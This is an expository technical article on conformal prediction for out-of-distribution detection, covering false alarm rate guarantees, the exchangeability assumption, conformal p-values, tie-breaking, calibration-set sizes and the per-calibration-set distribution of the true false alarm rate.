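# Guarantees on false alarms in out-of-distribution detection, and what they assume

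## What a false alarm is, and what can be guaranteed about it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that did not come from the distribution a machine-learning model is meant to handle. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also give one of those ten labels to a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence, because it has no "none of these" label. An OOD detector is a second component that flags such inputs. A false alarm occurs when the detector flags an input that did come from the intended distribution.

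Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn any model's scores into statements with a known error rate, can put an upper limit on how often false alarms happen. The limit holds for any network and any score if the ordinary inputs that arrive in use are exchangeable (defined below) with the examples used to set the detector's threshold. The limit's usefulness depends on whether this condition holds and on which inputs count as "ordinary".

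### From input to flag

A typical detector computes a numerical score $s(x)$ from the input $x$, usually with the network's help, and flags $x$ when $s(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold. A larger score means a more unusual input. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that compares about forty detection methods on common image collections, writes the detector in this form. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) notes that research has gone mainly into finding a better $s$. The choice of $\lambda$ has had less attention.

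Three scores are common. A classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. The simplest score is the negative of the largest softmax output, so it is high when that output is small. The energy score is computed directly from the logits $z_i$ as $-T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is a tuning constant, and is high when no class has a large logit. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from the input's features inside the network to the nearest class average, adjusted for how those features vary together in the training data.

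What follows a flag depends on the application. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) considers a system that ignores the network's output and falls back on a safe action. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes brain scans that go to a human expert when the detector flags them. In the fraud example in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022), someone reviews the flagged transaction by hand and may contact the customer. A false alarm therefore wastes an expert's time or discards an answer that the network would have got right.

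### Two errors, and two ways of naming them

The false alarm rate is the probability that the detector flags an in-distribution input. Detection power is the probability that it flags an OOD input, so one minus the power is the probability that it misses one. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate, but it also lowers the power or, at best, leaves it unchanged.

These names are clearer than the more common "false positive" and "true positive", which have opposite meanings in different papers. In *OpenOOD v1.5* the OOD inputs are the positives, as a disease is in a medical test. Vishwakarma and colleagues count the in-distribution inputs as positives, so their "false positive" is an OOD input that the system accepts as normal. Their method limits these missed OOD inputs, but the paper's title describes this as taming false positives, which readers used to the other convention will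 take to mean reducing false alarms.

| Term | If OOD inputs are the positives | If in-distribution inputs are the positives |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | False alarm rate | Share of OOD inputs missed |
| True positive rate | Detection power | One minus the false alarm rate |
| False positive rate at 95% true positive rate | False alarm rate when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD test inputs | Share of OOD inputs missed when the threshold lets 95% of in-distribution inputs through |

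The last row causes most of the trouble. Under the second convention, a "95% true positive rate" means that the threshold $\lambda$ was set so that 95% of a sample of in-distribution examples pass. The detector then flags the other 5%, but this empirical false alarm rate by itself guarantees nothing about future inputs. Suppose the sample has 200 photographs and ten of them score above the threshold. In another 200 from the same source, the share might easily be 3% or 8%, and if the source has changed, it might be anything. Novello and colleagues warn that error rates measured on a finite test set can be too optimistic for this reason, and that someone certifying a safety-critical detector would rather have an estimate that errs on the cautious side with a stated probability.

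The recipe also doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses. Vishwakarma and colleagues report that detectors with thresholds of this kind miss between 60 and 96% of OOD inputs in the original OpenOOD benchmark.

Under the first convention, the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs comes from the benchmark's own OOD images. A user who doesn't know what unusual inputs will turn up can't set that threshold, so the resulting false alarm rate is useful for ranking scores but is little help in predicting the rate in service.

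### The hypothesis that a flag rejects

Statisticians treat the detector as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the input came from the reference distribution:

$$H_0: x \sim P.$$

A flag rejects $H_0$, and a false alarm, or type I error, is a rejection when $H_0$ is true. Bates and colleagues set the problem up this way for outliers in general, and Novello and colleagues apply the same setup to OOD scores. If $P$ were known, the p-value of an input would be the probability that a fresh draw from $P$ scores at least as high, and a detector that flagged every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less would have a false alarm rate of at most 5%. But nobody knows the distribution of, say, photographs, so a conformal p-value replaces the unknown probability with a count over a calibration set, which is a collection of in-distribution examples held out from training.

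$H_0$ is a claim about where an input came from, not what it looks like, and the same picture could in principle come from $P$ or from somewhere else. Whether an alarm is false therefore depends on what $P$ includes. *OpenOOD v1.5* counts a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, whereas a calibration set of sharp photographs describes a narrower $P$.

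Magesh and colleagues object to the usual null hypothesis on other grounds. It describes the classical problem of finding outliers, they argue, and leaves out the model, although the purpose of OOD detection is to flag untrustworthy outputs of one particular model. Their alternative starts from the joint distribution of an input $X$ drawn from $P$ and the model's own output $\hat{Y}$ for it. The null hypothesis is then that the new input and its *true* label follow this joint distribution:

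$$H_0: (X_{\text{test}}, Y_{\text{test}}) \sim P_{X,\hat{Y}}.$$

The variant hypothesis can be false either because the input is out-of-distribution or because the model has not captured how the input relates to its label. The choice of hypothesis therefore affects what counts as a false alarm. If the network reliably mistakes an everyday photograph of a cat for a dog, flagging that photograph is a false alarm under the usual hypothesis but arguably a success under the variant.

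The variant is hard to test because nobody has the true label at the moment of use. Magesh and colleagues consider replacing the label with the model's prediction and estimating the joint distribution from the training data. But a good model predicts nearly every training label correctly, so this estimate coincides with one that does not involve the model. They conclude that a detector needs further quantities from inside the network, such as its intermediate features, in addition to the input and the final output. This is a reasonable argument for richer scores, but it has less effect on what their experiments count as an error. They calibrate on 5,000 images from the in-distribution training data and take all the OOD inputs from other image collections, which matches the usual definition.

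### Exchangeability

Data are exchangeable when their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Suppose three calibration photographs and one new one are exchangeable, and no two have the same score. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new photograph has the highest score with probability one in four. This holds regardless of how good the network is or what shape $P$ has.

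Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws can be dependent. For example, if someone draws every ball, one at a time, from an urn with one red ball and three green ones, the draws are exchangeable because the red ball is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth. They are dependent because only green balls remain after the red one is drawn. In the same way, shuffling an archive of images before splitting it into a calibration part and a test part makes the two parts exchangeable, wherever the archive came from.

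Exchangeability can fail for video. Suppose the calibration set is 99 frames from one drive through a city, and the new input is a frame from a different drive. Frames from the same drive share the light, the weather and the camera, so they resemble one another more than they resemble the new frame, and swapping the new frame with a calibration frame would change the joint distribution. With a threshold at the highest of the 99 calibration scores, exchangeability would give a false alarm rate of about 1%. But in the extreme case where all frames of one drive have practically the same score, a false alarm occurs whenever the new drive scores higher than the calibration drive. For two drives picked at random from the same source, that happens about 50% of the time, even though both drives are ordinary and each frame on its own comes from the same distribution. Collecting a thousand more frames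 from the first drive would not lower this rate, but using one frame from each of 99 separate drives would, if those drives and the new one came from the same source.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which uses conformal prediction to set an OOD threshold, lists exchangeability among the method's "mild assumptions". This is the usual description, and it is fair in comparison with common alternatives such as assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution. But how mild the assumption is depends on the data. Shuffling an archive makes its items exchangeable, whereas assuming that images from a camera on a moving vehicle are exchangeable is a strong claim about the world.

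### Why detection power has no such bound

The false alarm rate depends only on the detector and $P$, and the user has a sample from $P$. Detection power depends on the detector and on another distribution $Q$, which could be almost anything and from which the user has no sample. A bound on the false alarm rate therefore requires no knowledge of OOD inputs, but it also gives no information about detection power. For example, a detector that ignores its input and flags 5% of the time at random satisfies a 5% bound exactly, but it is useless because it also catches only 5% of OOD inputs, whatever they are.

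Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that for any score, there are OOD distributions against which its power equals its false alarm rate at every threshold, even if the score uses exact knowledge of $P$. The proof requires only that different inputs can share a score, which is a weak condition when the score reduces a whole image to one number. It constructs a $Q$ that gives the same distribution of scores as $P$ but changes which inputs produce each score. For example, suppose twenty photographs are equally probable under $P$ and the score is based on that probability, so all twenty share a score. Let $Q$ produce only one of the twenty, as often as $P$ produces all twenty combined, and otherwise match $P$. A person watching the stream of inputs would soon notice the repeated picture, but the detector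 judges one input at a time, and the scores have exactly the same distribution under $Q$ as under $P$.

Magesh and colleagues give an example in which a detector adds two independent scores, each with a standard normal distribution for ordinary inputs. If OOD inputs raise the mean of the first score by one and lower the mean of the second by one, the sum has the same distribution for both kinds of input, so the detector flags OOD inputs exactly as often as ordinary ones.

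These distributions are contrived, each made to defeat one score, and may not occur naturally, but detection can also fail on data that nobody constructed to fool it. Generative models, which estimate how probable an image is, have been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Some assigned *higher* probability to pictures of house numbers than to the pictures they were trained on, and detection based on those estimates did worse than chance. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think it unlikely that the standard test collections overlap, since nobody would expect to find a house number among draws from CIFAR-10, however many were made. With no overlap, a perfect model of $P$ would separate the two collections completely, but actual models are imperfect.

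Less dramatic failures are also common with classifiers. In one experiment by Magesh and colleagues, which used a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of 10%, the energy score detected 96.9% of images from LSUN, a collection of scenes, but only 42.4% of images of house numbers. A user could not have known from the false alarm rate which power to expect.

Power can be guaranteed under some assumptions about the OOD inputs. Fang (2024) proves in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that learning to detect them is impossible in several general settings, and gives conditions under which it is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) contains a positive result for when a fixed minimum distance separates the in-distribution inputs from the OOD ones. In-distribution data alone isn't enough to determine whether a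 given application meets such conditions.

The other option is to collect evidence about OOD inputs during use. In Vishwakarma and colleagues' scheme, an expert labels every flagged input and a random fraction of the accepted ones. The system then adjusts its threshold to keep an upper confidence limit on the share of OOD inputs it misses below a chosen level, such as 5%. The proof requires that the distributions do not change over time. The system also has to send every input to the expert at first, because it starts with no OOD examples to estimate from. The method keeps false alarms as low as it can within the limit on misses, but it does not guarantee a maximum false alarm rate. If the OOD inputs look much like ordinary ones, the expert may end up reading most of the ordinary ones too.

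## The bound that holds on average over calibration sets

A conformal p-value turns the calibration scores into a threshold. The proof that the false alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level is only a few lines long.

### The procedure

1. Train the network and choose the score $s$. Neither may change after this step.
2. Compute the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of the $n$ calibration examples, which played no part in step 1.
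3. When a new input $x$ arrives, compute $s(x)$ and count the calibration scores that are at least as large.
4. Add one to the count and divide by $n+1$. The result is the conformal p-value. Flag the input if it is at most $\alpha$, the highest false alarm rate the user will accept.

In symbols, the p-value is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) give the procedure in this form in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*. Bates and colleagues use the same formula with the inequality reversed, because in their paper a small score marks an unusual input.

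Suppose the calibration set has 99 photographs and $\alpha = 0.05$. If four of them score at least as high as the new photograph, its p-value is $(1+4)/100 = 0.05$ and the detector flags it. If five do, the p-value is 0.06 and the photograph passes. So the detector flags a photograph exactly when it scores above the fifth-highest calibration score. The user can therefore sort the calibration scores once and keep the fifth-highest as the threshold, without computing a p-value for each new photograph.

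The added one counts the new input, which is always at least as unusual as itself. Without it, the bound fails. With 20 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, a detector that used the plain fraction of calibration scores would flag an input when at most one of the 20 scored at least as high. An ordinary input ranks in the top two of the 21 scores with probability 2/21, so the false alarm rate would be about 9.5%, nearly double the intended 5%.

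### Why the bound holds

If no two scores are equal, then under exchangeability the score of an ordinary new input is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, as with the four photographs in the previous section. With 99 calibration photographs, the detector flags a new photograph when its score is among the five highest of the 100, which happens with probability 5/100 if the photograph is ordinary.

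The general argument also covers ties. Write $s_{n+1}$ for the new score, and let $R_i$ be the number of the $n+1$ scores that are at least $s_i$, counting $s_i$ itself. The p-value of the new input is then $R_{n+1}/(n+1)$. Let $k$ be $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down to a whole number. The detector flags the new input when $R_{n+1} \le k$.

Whatever the scores, at most $k$ of the $n+1$ inputs can have $R_i \le k$. If $m$ inputs do, the one with the lowest score among them has $R_i \ge m$, because all $m$ score at least as high as it does. Its $R_i$ is also at most $k$, so $m \le k$.

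Under exchangeability, each of the $n+1$ inputs has the same probability of belonging to the group. These equal probabilities add up to the group's expected size, which is at most $k$. Therefore

$$\Pr(p(x) \le \alpha) \;\le\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

Without ties, the group has exactly $k$ members and the false alarm rate is exactly $k/(n+1)$. This rate is less than $1/(n+1)$ below $\alpha$, and the difference comes only from rounding. With a thousand calibration examples and a continuous score, setting $\alpha$ to 5% gives a false alarm rate between 4.9% and 5%. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) states the corresponding two-sided bound for prediction sets, which are sets of labels that contain the true label with a chosen probability.

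That figure is an average, because the probability in the proof covers the draw of the calibration set as well as the draw of the new input. A particular calibration set can give a higher or lower rate. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2007) makes a related distinction between guarantees with one parameter and guarantees with two. The bound above has one parameter, the tolerated error probability. A guarantee for a rule that will be used repeatedly usually has a second, the probability that the rule's error rate is within the tolerated level.

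### Ties and random tie-breaking

Ties can only lower the false alarm rate. Suppose the score is the number of networks in a group of five that disagree with the majority, which can take only a few values, and ten of the 99 calibration photographs have the highest possible score. A new photograph with that score gets a p-value of 0.11. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector therefore raises no false alarms with this calibration set, but it also detects no out-of-distribution photographs.

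A smoothed p-value removes the slack. As *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), a paper on a software library for conformal prediction, sets out, it counts the strictly larger scores in full and multiplies the number of equal scores, including the new one, by a random number $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_\tau(x) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i > s_{n+1}\} + \tau\,\#\{i : s_i = s_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

If $\tau$ is uniform and independent of the data, the false alarm rate is exactly $\alpha$. But the same photograph may then pass one day and raise an alarm the next. If every input has the same score, smoothing produces the useless detector from the previous section, which flags 5% of inputs at random.

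### The smallest possible p-value

The unsmoothed p-value can't fall below $1/(n+1)$, its value when the new input scores higher than every calibration example. If $n$ is so small that $1/(n+1)$ is greater than the chosen $\alpha$, the detector never flags anything. It satisfies the bound because its false alarm rate is zero, but its detection power is also zero.

| Calibration examples | Smallest p-value | False alarm rate at $\alpha = 0.05$ | False alarm rate at $\alpha = 0.001$ |
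|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.0526 | 0 (never flags) | 0 (never flags) |
| 19 | 0.05 | 5% | 0 (never flags) |
| 30 | 0.0323 | 3.2% | 0 (never flags) |
| 99 | 0.01 | 5% | 0 (never flags) |
| 998 | 0.001001 | 4.9% | 0 (never flags) |
| 999 | 0.001 | 5% | 0.1% |

*Rates assume that no two scores are equal.*

The last column matters most for systems that handle many inputs. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a camera that takes 10,000 ordinary pictures a day would cause 500 false alarms a day on average, so its operator might prefer $\alpha = 0.001$. This level requires at least 999 calibration examples. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest calibration score. If one of the calibration pictures were a corrupted file with an enormous score, the detector would miss every OOD input that scored lower.

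Random tie-breaking gets below the floor, but in a way that few users would want. With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.001$, a smoothed detector randomly flags about one in ten of the inputs that score above the whole calibration set. This gives the right false alarm rate, but the detector accepts the rest of those inputs however strange they look.

Hennhöfer and colleagues offer two other options in nonconform, their Python package for conformal anomaly detection. One fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and reads the p-value off the curve, which allows arbitrarily small values. They warn that this variant isn't conformal and has no guarantee for a finite sample, because it depends on the shape of the curve beyond the largest score, where there are no data. The other splits the ordinary examples into, say, ten parts, trains a detector on nine, scores the tenth, and repeats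 this until every example has a score from a detector that did not train on it. All the examples then serve for both training and calibration. The guarantees for such schemes vary by method and are not equivalent to the exact guarantee for a single split.

### What the proof uses

The proof assumes that the new ordinary input is exchangeable with the calibration examples and that the score treats all $n+1$ inputs the same way. These assumptions make the scores exchangeable, which is enough for the counting argument. The bound therefore still holds if the inputs change but the distribution of their scores doesn't, as might happen with a slightly different camera.

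The usual way to meet the condition on the score is to fix the score before looking at the calibration data. A network trained on the calibration photographs might well give them lower scores than equally ordinary new ones, which would raise the false alarm rate. The score also has to stay fixed while the detector is in use. Hennhöfer and colleagues list several detectors in PyOD, a popular Python library for outlier detection, whose scores don't come from a fixed function after training, including COPOD and ECOD. Wrapping these detectors in a conformal procedure produces numbers that look like p-values but have no guarantee.

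A score may also depend on the calibration data if it treats all $n+1$ points alike. If the score is the distance to the nearest calibration example, each calibration example scores zero because it is at distance zero from itself. Any new input that isn't an exact copy of one then scores higher than all 99, so the detector flags it. Adding the new input to the pool and measuring each of the 100 points against the other 99 fixes this. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) explains that a transformation that treats one observation differently from the others will usually destroy exchangeability, even if the original data had it.

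*Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, defines the p-value in this symmetric form, which researchers call full or transductive conformal prediction. It needs no separate calibration set, so all the ordinary examples can be used to fit the score. But the scores of the old examples then depend on the new one, and as *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) points out, the user has to retrain the scoring model for each new example. Retraining is feasible for nearest neighbours but hardly for a large neural network, so nearly all conformal OOD detectors use the split version.

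The proof assumes nothing about the network's quality or the shape of the distribution $P$, which may be continuous, discrete or a mixture, and it uses no OOD examples. A network with random weights would also satisfy the bound, though it would probably detect few OOD inputs.

### From support vectors to ships

Conformal prediction began as a way to attach confidence to a label. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) addressed how far to trust a classifier's answer for one new example. The classifier was a support-vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary that depends on a small subset of the examples, called support vectors. The method adds the new example to the $l$ training examples, first with one label and then with the other, and counts the support vectors each time.

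The reasoning is close to the rank proof. Suppose that, with one of the labels, 5% of the $l+1$ examples are support vectors and the new example is among them. If the label were right, the new example would be no different from the others and would have only a 5% chance of being a support vector, so the result is evidence against the label. Gammerman and colleagues describe this evidence as the prize in a fair lottery. The prize is $(l+1)$ divided by the number of support vectors if the new example is a support vector, and zero otherwise. Averaged over all orderings of the data, the prize is exactly one. The probability of a prize of $1/\epsilon$ or more is therefore at most $\epsilon$, and so is the probability that the method makes a wrong prediction while reporting a confidence of $1-\epsilon$ or higher.

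Gammerman and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, separating twos from sevens with 800 training examples and 100 test examples. The method made five errors and left one example undecided, while the ordinary support-vector machine made one error. They concluded that optimizing confidence and optimizing accuracy are to some degree different tasks.

An older procedure for nonparametric prediction, by the statistician Fraser, is a special case of the 1998 scheme. Bates and colleagues trace a related line of work, on regions that contain a stated share of a population, to Wilks, Wald and Tukey. Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk published the version with p-values in 1999. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002, which made the method practical for models that are slow to train. In 2005, Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published the standard book, *Algorithmic Learning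 in a Random World*.

Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman, at the University of Skövde in Sweden, applied the method to anomaly detection. They began with ship traffic in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2010). A year later, they presented a detector for whole trajectories in *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2011). An unusual route or an unexpected stop may be a sign of smuggling, hijacking or a coming collision, but there are too many tracks for human analysts to watch. Existing algorithms had many parameters to tune and could have high false alarm rates.

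*Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2012) sets out the general algorithm, the Conformal Anomaly Detector. The detector scores each example in the pool, including the new one, against all the others, computes a smoothed p-value for the new example, and reports an anomaly when that p-value is below a threshold $\epsilon$. The pool grows as new examples arrive. If the ordinary examples are independent draws from one distribution, the share of them that the detector flags should settle close to $\epsilon$ over time. Laxhammar and Falkman call this a well-calibrated false alarm rate.

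They also describe the p-value as the probability of a false alarm, which is too loose. The theorem guarantees that an ordinary vessel has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of falling below the threshold. A p-value of 0.003 doesn't mean that a vessel has a 0.3% chance of being ordinary. That chance also depends on how common anomalous vessels are and how they score, and the calibration data contain no information about either.

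Two practical problems in the 2012 paper affect the guarantee. The first is deciding which new tracks should join the pool. Ideally someone would check every track before it joined, but the detector is meant to spare people that work. If only unflagged tracks join, the pool loses the most unusual of the ordinary tracks, so later ordinary tracks look more extreme and false alarms increase. If every track joins, real anomalies enter the pool and make the next anomaly look normal. Laxhammar and Falkman suggest a compromise in which a person checks only the flagged tracks, and every track joins except the confirmed anomalies. Anomalies that the detector misses still join the pool.

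The second problem is that a surveillance system can't wait for a ship to finish its voyage. It has to test the track repeatedly as it lengthens, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. Laxhammar and Falkman's solution is a score that never falls as the track grows, such as the largest outlier score of any stretch of the route so far. If a partial track scores high enough to raise an alarm, the complete track will too. The probability of a false alarm at any point during the voyage is therefore no greater than the probability of one at its end, which is at most $\epsilon$.

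Comparing every pair of tracks for each new arrival is slow, and *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2015) brought the split version to anomaly detection. Researchers have since applied conformal detectors to other kinds of data. For example, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) bounds the false alarm rate for sequences of events in continuous time.

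### iDECODe

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *iDECODe*, carried the split version over to OOD detection with neural networks. Their contribution is mainly a new score, which measures how predictably a network responds when someone transforms the input. A network is equivariant to a transformation $g$ if changing the input by $g$ changes the output in a known way:

$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x)).$$

For instance, a classifier trained on rotated pictures of cats should still output "cat" when a picture is rotated, so here $g'$ leaves the output unchanged. Networks usually learn such behaviour from examples, so it should hold better for inputs like the training data than for others. Kaur and colleagues score each input by how far the network departs from this behaviour on it.

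They give two ways to measure it. One is to compare the classifier's outputs for the original and the transformed input. The choice of distance matters, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, did relatively poorly. This is probably because a classifier may give nearly equal probabilities to all classes for an OOD input both before and after the transformation, so the two outputs agree and the input looks normal. The other way is to train a network to predict which transformation was applied and use its prediction error as the score. In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, the transformations combined a change of scale, a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees and small shifts of the four corners.

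A score from a single transformation is noisy, since an OOD input may by chance behave like an ordinary one. iDECODe therefore draws several transformations at random for each input and adds up the errors. Because two identical pictures can now get different scores, the proof of the guarantee treats each picture together with its own random transformations as a single draw. If the calibration pictures and the new picture are independent draws from one distribution, and the transformations are drawn independently from another, then these combined draws are exchangeable and so are their scores.

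The appendix's wording is slightly wrong at this step, because it describes the scores as identically distributed even after one fixes which transformations each picture received. A picture rotated a lot will tend to score differently from one rotated a little. But the proof needs the scores to be identically distributed only when the transformations stay random, and they are. In practice, the guarantee requires using the same rule to choose transformations for calibration and new inputs. Drawing mild ones for calibration and strong ones in use would break it.

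The theorem then states that, without ties, the p-value of an ordinary input is equally likely to be any of $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \dots, 1$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples. Its corollary bounds the probability of a false detection by $\epsilon$. Kaur and colleagues call the false alarm rate the "false detection rate" and abbreviate it to FDR, which usually stands for the false discovery rate. Their algorithm flags an input only when its p-value is strictly below $\epsilon$. With 99 calibration examples and $\epsilon = 0.05$, it would flag an input when at most three of them score as high as it does, so the actual false alarm rate would be 4%.

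The corollary follows from the same rank argument as before, and it would hold for any other score. The lower limit on p-values also applies. For their audio experiments, Kaur and colleagues held out fifteen recordings from each of five classes for calibration, so no p-value could be below 1/76, or about 1.3%. A detector set to a false alarm rate of 1% would therefore never have flagged anything.

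The new score affects only the detection power. With a threshold that flagged 10% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, going from one transformation to five raised the share of house-number images detected from 84.1 to 93.8%. For CIFAR-100, which has similar small pictures from a hundred other classes, the share rose only from 43.8 to 48.7%. Without the conformal step, the raw single-transformation score detected almost the same shares, 84.2 and 43.8%. This is expected because the p-value preserves the order of the scores, except that some close scores get the same p-value.

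## How far the rate can stray for one calibration set

A company that installs an OOD detector usually collects one calibration set, computes one threshold and keeps it for months. The bound in the previous section averages over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. If its set contains too few of the less typical ordinary inputs, the threshold is too low, and the false alarm rate stays above the chosen level until the company changes the threshold, however many inputs the detector processes.

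Bates and colleagues describe a researcher who acquires an expensive set of clean examples and builds a detector on it. Under the marginal guarantee, such detectors work on average across researchers with different data sets, which Bates and colleagues say may not fully satisfy any one researcher. The average false alarm rate would be 5%, for example, if half the researchers had a rate of zero and the other half had 10%. The rate varies much less than that when the calibration set is large, and a short calculation gives its exact distribution.

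### The distribution of the true rate

Once the network, the score and the calibration set are fixed, the detector flags any input that scores above the $\ell$-th highest calibration score, where $\ell$ (called $k$ in the previous section) is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. The true false alarm rate is then a single number, the probability that a fresh ordinary input scores above this threshold. The user can't observe this rate, and another calibration set would have given a different one.

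Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, derived how the true false alarm rate varies between calibration sets. Suppose the scores of ordinary inputs are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so there are no ties. The tail probability of a calibration score is the probability that a fresh ordinary input scores higher. Tail probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1, because 5% of ordinary inputs are among the most unusual 5%, and the same holds for every other percentage. The highest score has the smallest tail probability, so the true false alarm rate, which is the tail probability of the $\ell$-th highest score, is the $\ell$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers.

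The $\ell$-th smallest number exceeds a value $E$ exactly when at most $\ell-1$ of the $n$ numbers are $E$ or less. Each of them is $E$ or less with probability $E$, so

$$\Pr(\text{rate} > E) = \sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} \binom{n}{j} E^j (1-E)^{n-j}.$$

Vovk gives the result in this binomial form. Bates and colleagues restate it as a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1:

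$$\text{rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell).$$

The mean of this Beta distribution is $\ell/(n+1)$, the marginal false alarm rate from the previous section. The distribution does not depend on the network or on $P$, so the false alarm rate varies just as much with a good score as with a bad one. When scores can tie, the false alarm rate is no more likely to exceed a given level than the Beta distribution implies. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this result for prediction sets.

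| Target $\alpha$ | Calibration examples | Average rate | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets | Relative spread | Chance that the rate exceeds $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9.9% | 5.5–15.2% | 30% | 45% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10.0% | 8.5–11.6% | 9.5% | 48% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10.0% | 9.5–10.5% | 3.0% | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99% | 0.05–2.95% | 99% | 37% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.54–1.57% | 31% | 46% |
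| 1% | 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.84–1.17% | 9.9% | 49% |

*Calculated from the Beta distribution. Relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean.*

The relative spread follows from the variance of the Beta distribution:

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{n+1-\ell}{\ell\,(n+2)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{n\alpha}}.$$

For small $\alpha$, the standard deviation of the false alarm rate, relative to the target, falls as $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. The product $n\alpha$ is roughly the number of calibration examples at or above the threshold, and these few examples determine where the threshold lies. A target ten times lower therefore requires ten times as many examples for the same relative precision. With 1,600 examples, the rate exceeds 12% for only about one calibration set in 200 when the target is 10%, and exceeds 1.5% for about one in 30 when the target is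 1%.

Vovk also gives a simpler bound that needs no binomial sum. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rate is at most $\alpha + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. For 1,000 examples, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this bound is 8.9%, and the exact formula gives 6.2%. The simpler bound is useful for rough planning, but a computer can evaluate the exact formula instantly.

In the example from the first section, a threshold let through 190 of 200 photographs. The same formula gives, with 95% confidence, a true false alarm rate of at most 8.3%. Vovk notes that such results closely resemble the older practice of fixing a rule first and then counting its errors on held-out data, which gives the same bound here.

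### Thresholds with a stated confidence

The last column of the table shows that when a threshold is set so that the false alarm rate averages $\alpha$, roughly half of all users get a rate above $\alpha$. A user who wants more assurance can raise the threshold until the rate is at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of drawing a calibration set that gives a rate above $\alpha$.

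The highest calibration score is the simplest such threshold. Its false alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if none of the $n$ examples belongs to the most unusual fraction $\alpha$ of ordinary inputs, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. The user therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Target $\alpha$ | Marginal guarantee | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
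|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

*Smallest calibration set that allows a detector to flag anything under each guarantee.*

Keeping the false alarm rate at or below the target $\alpha$ with 95% confidence takes at least about $3/\alpha$ calibration examples. The marginal guarantee needs only a third as many, but at that minimum about 37% of calibration sets give a rate above the target. The camera from the previous section takes 10,000 ordinary pictures a day and has 999 calibration examples and a target of 0.1%. Averaged over calibration sets, it causes ten false alarms a day, but with one calibration set in twenty it would cause about 30 or more every day.

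Using the highest score as the threshold is very cautious. With 59 examples, the false alarm rate then averages 1/60, or 1.7%, a third of the 5% that the user was willing to accept. A larger calibration set allows a lower threshold at the same confidence. In general, the threshold is the $k$-th highest score, where $k$ is the largest number for which the binomial sum above, with $E=\alpha$ and $k$ in place of $\ell$, is at most $\delta$. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = \delta = 5\%$, this is the 39th-highest score, and the false alarm rate averages 3.9%. The marginal guarantee would have allowed the 50th-highest score.

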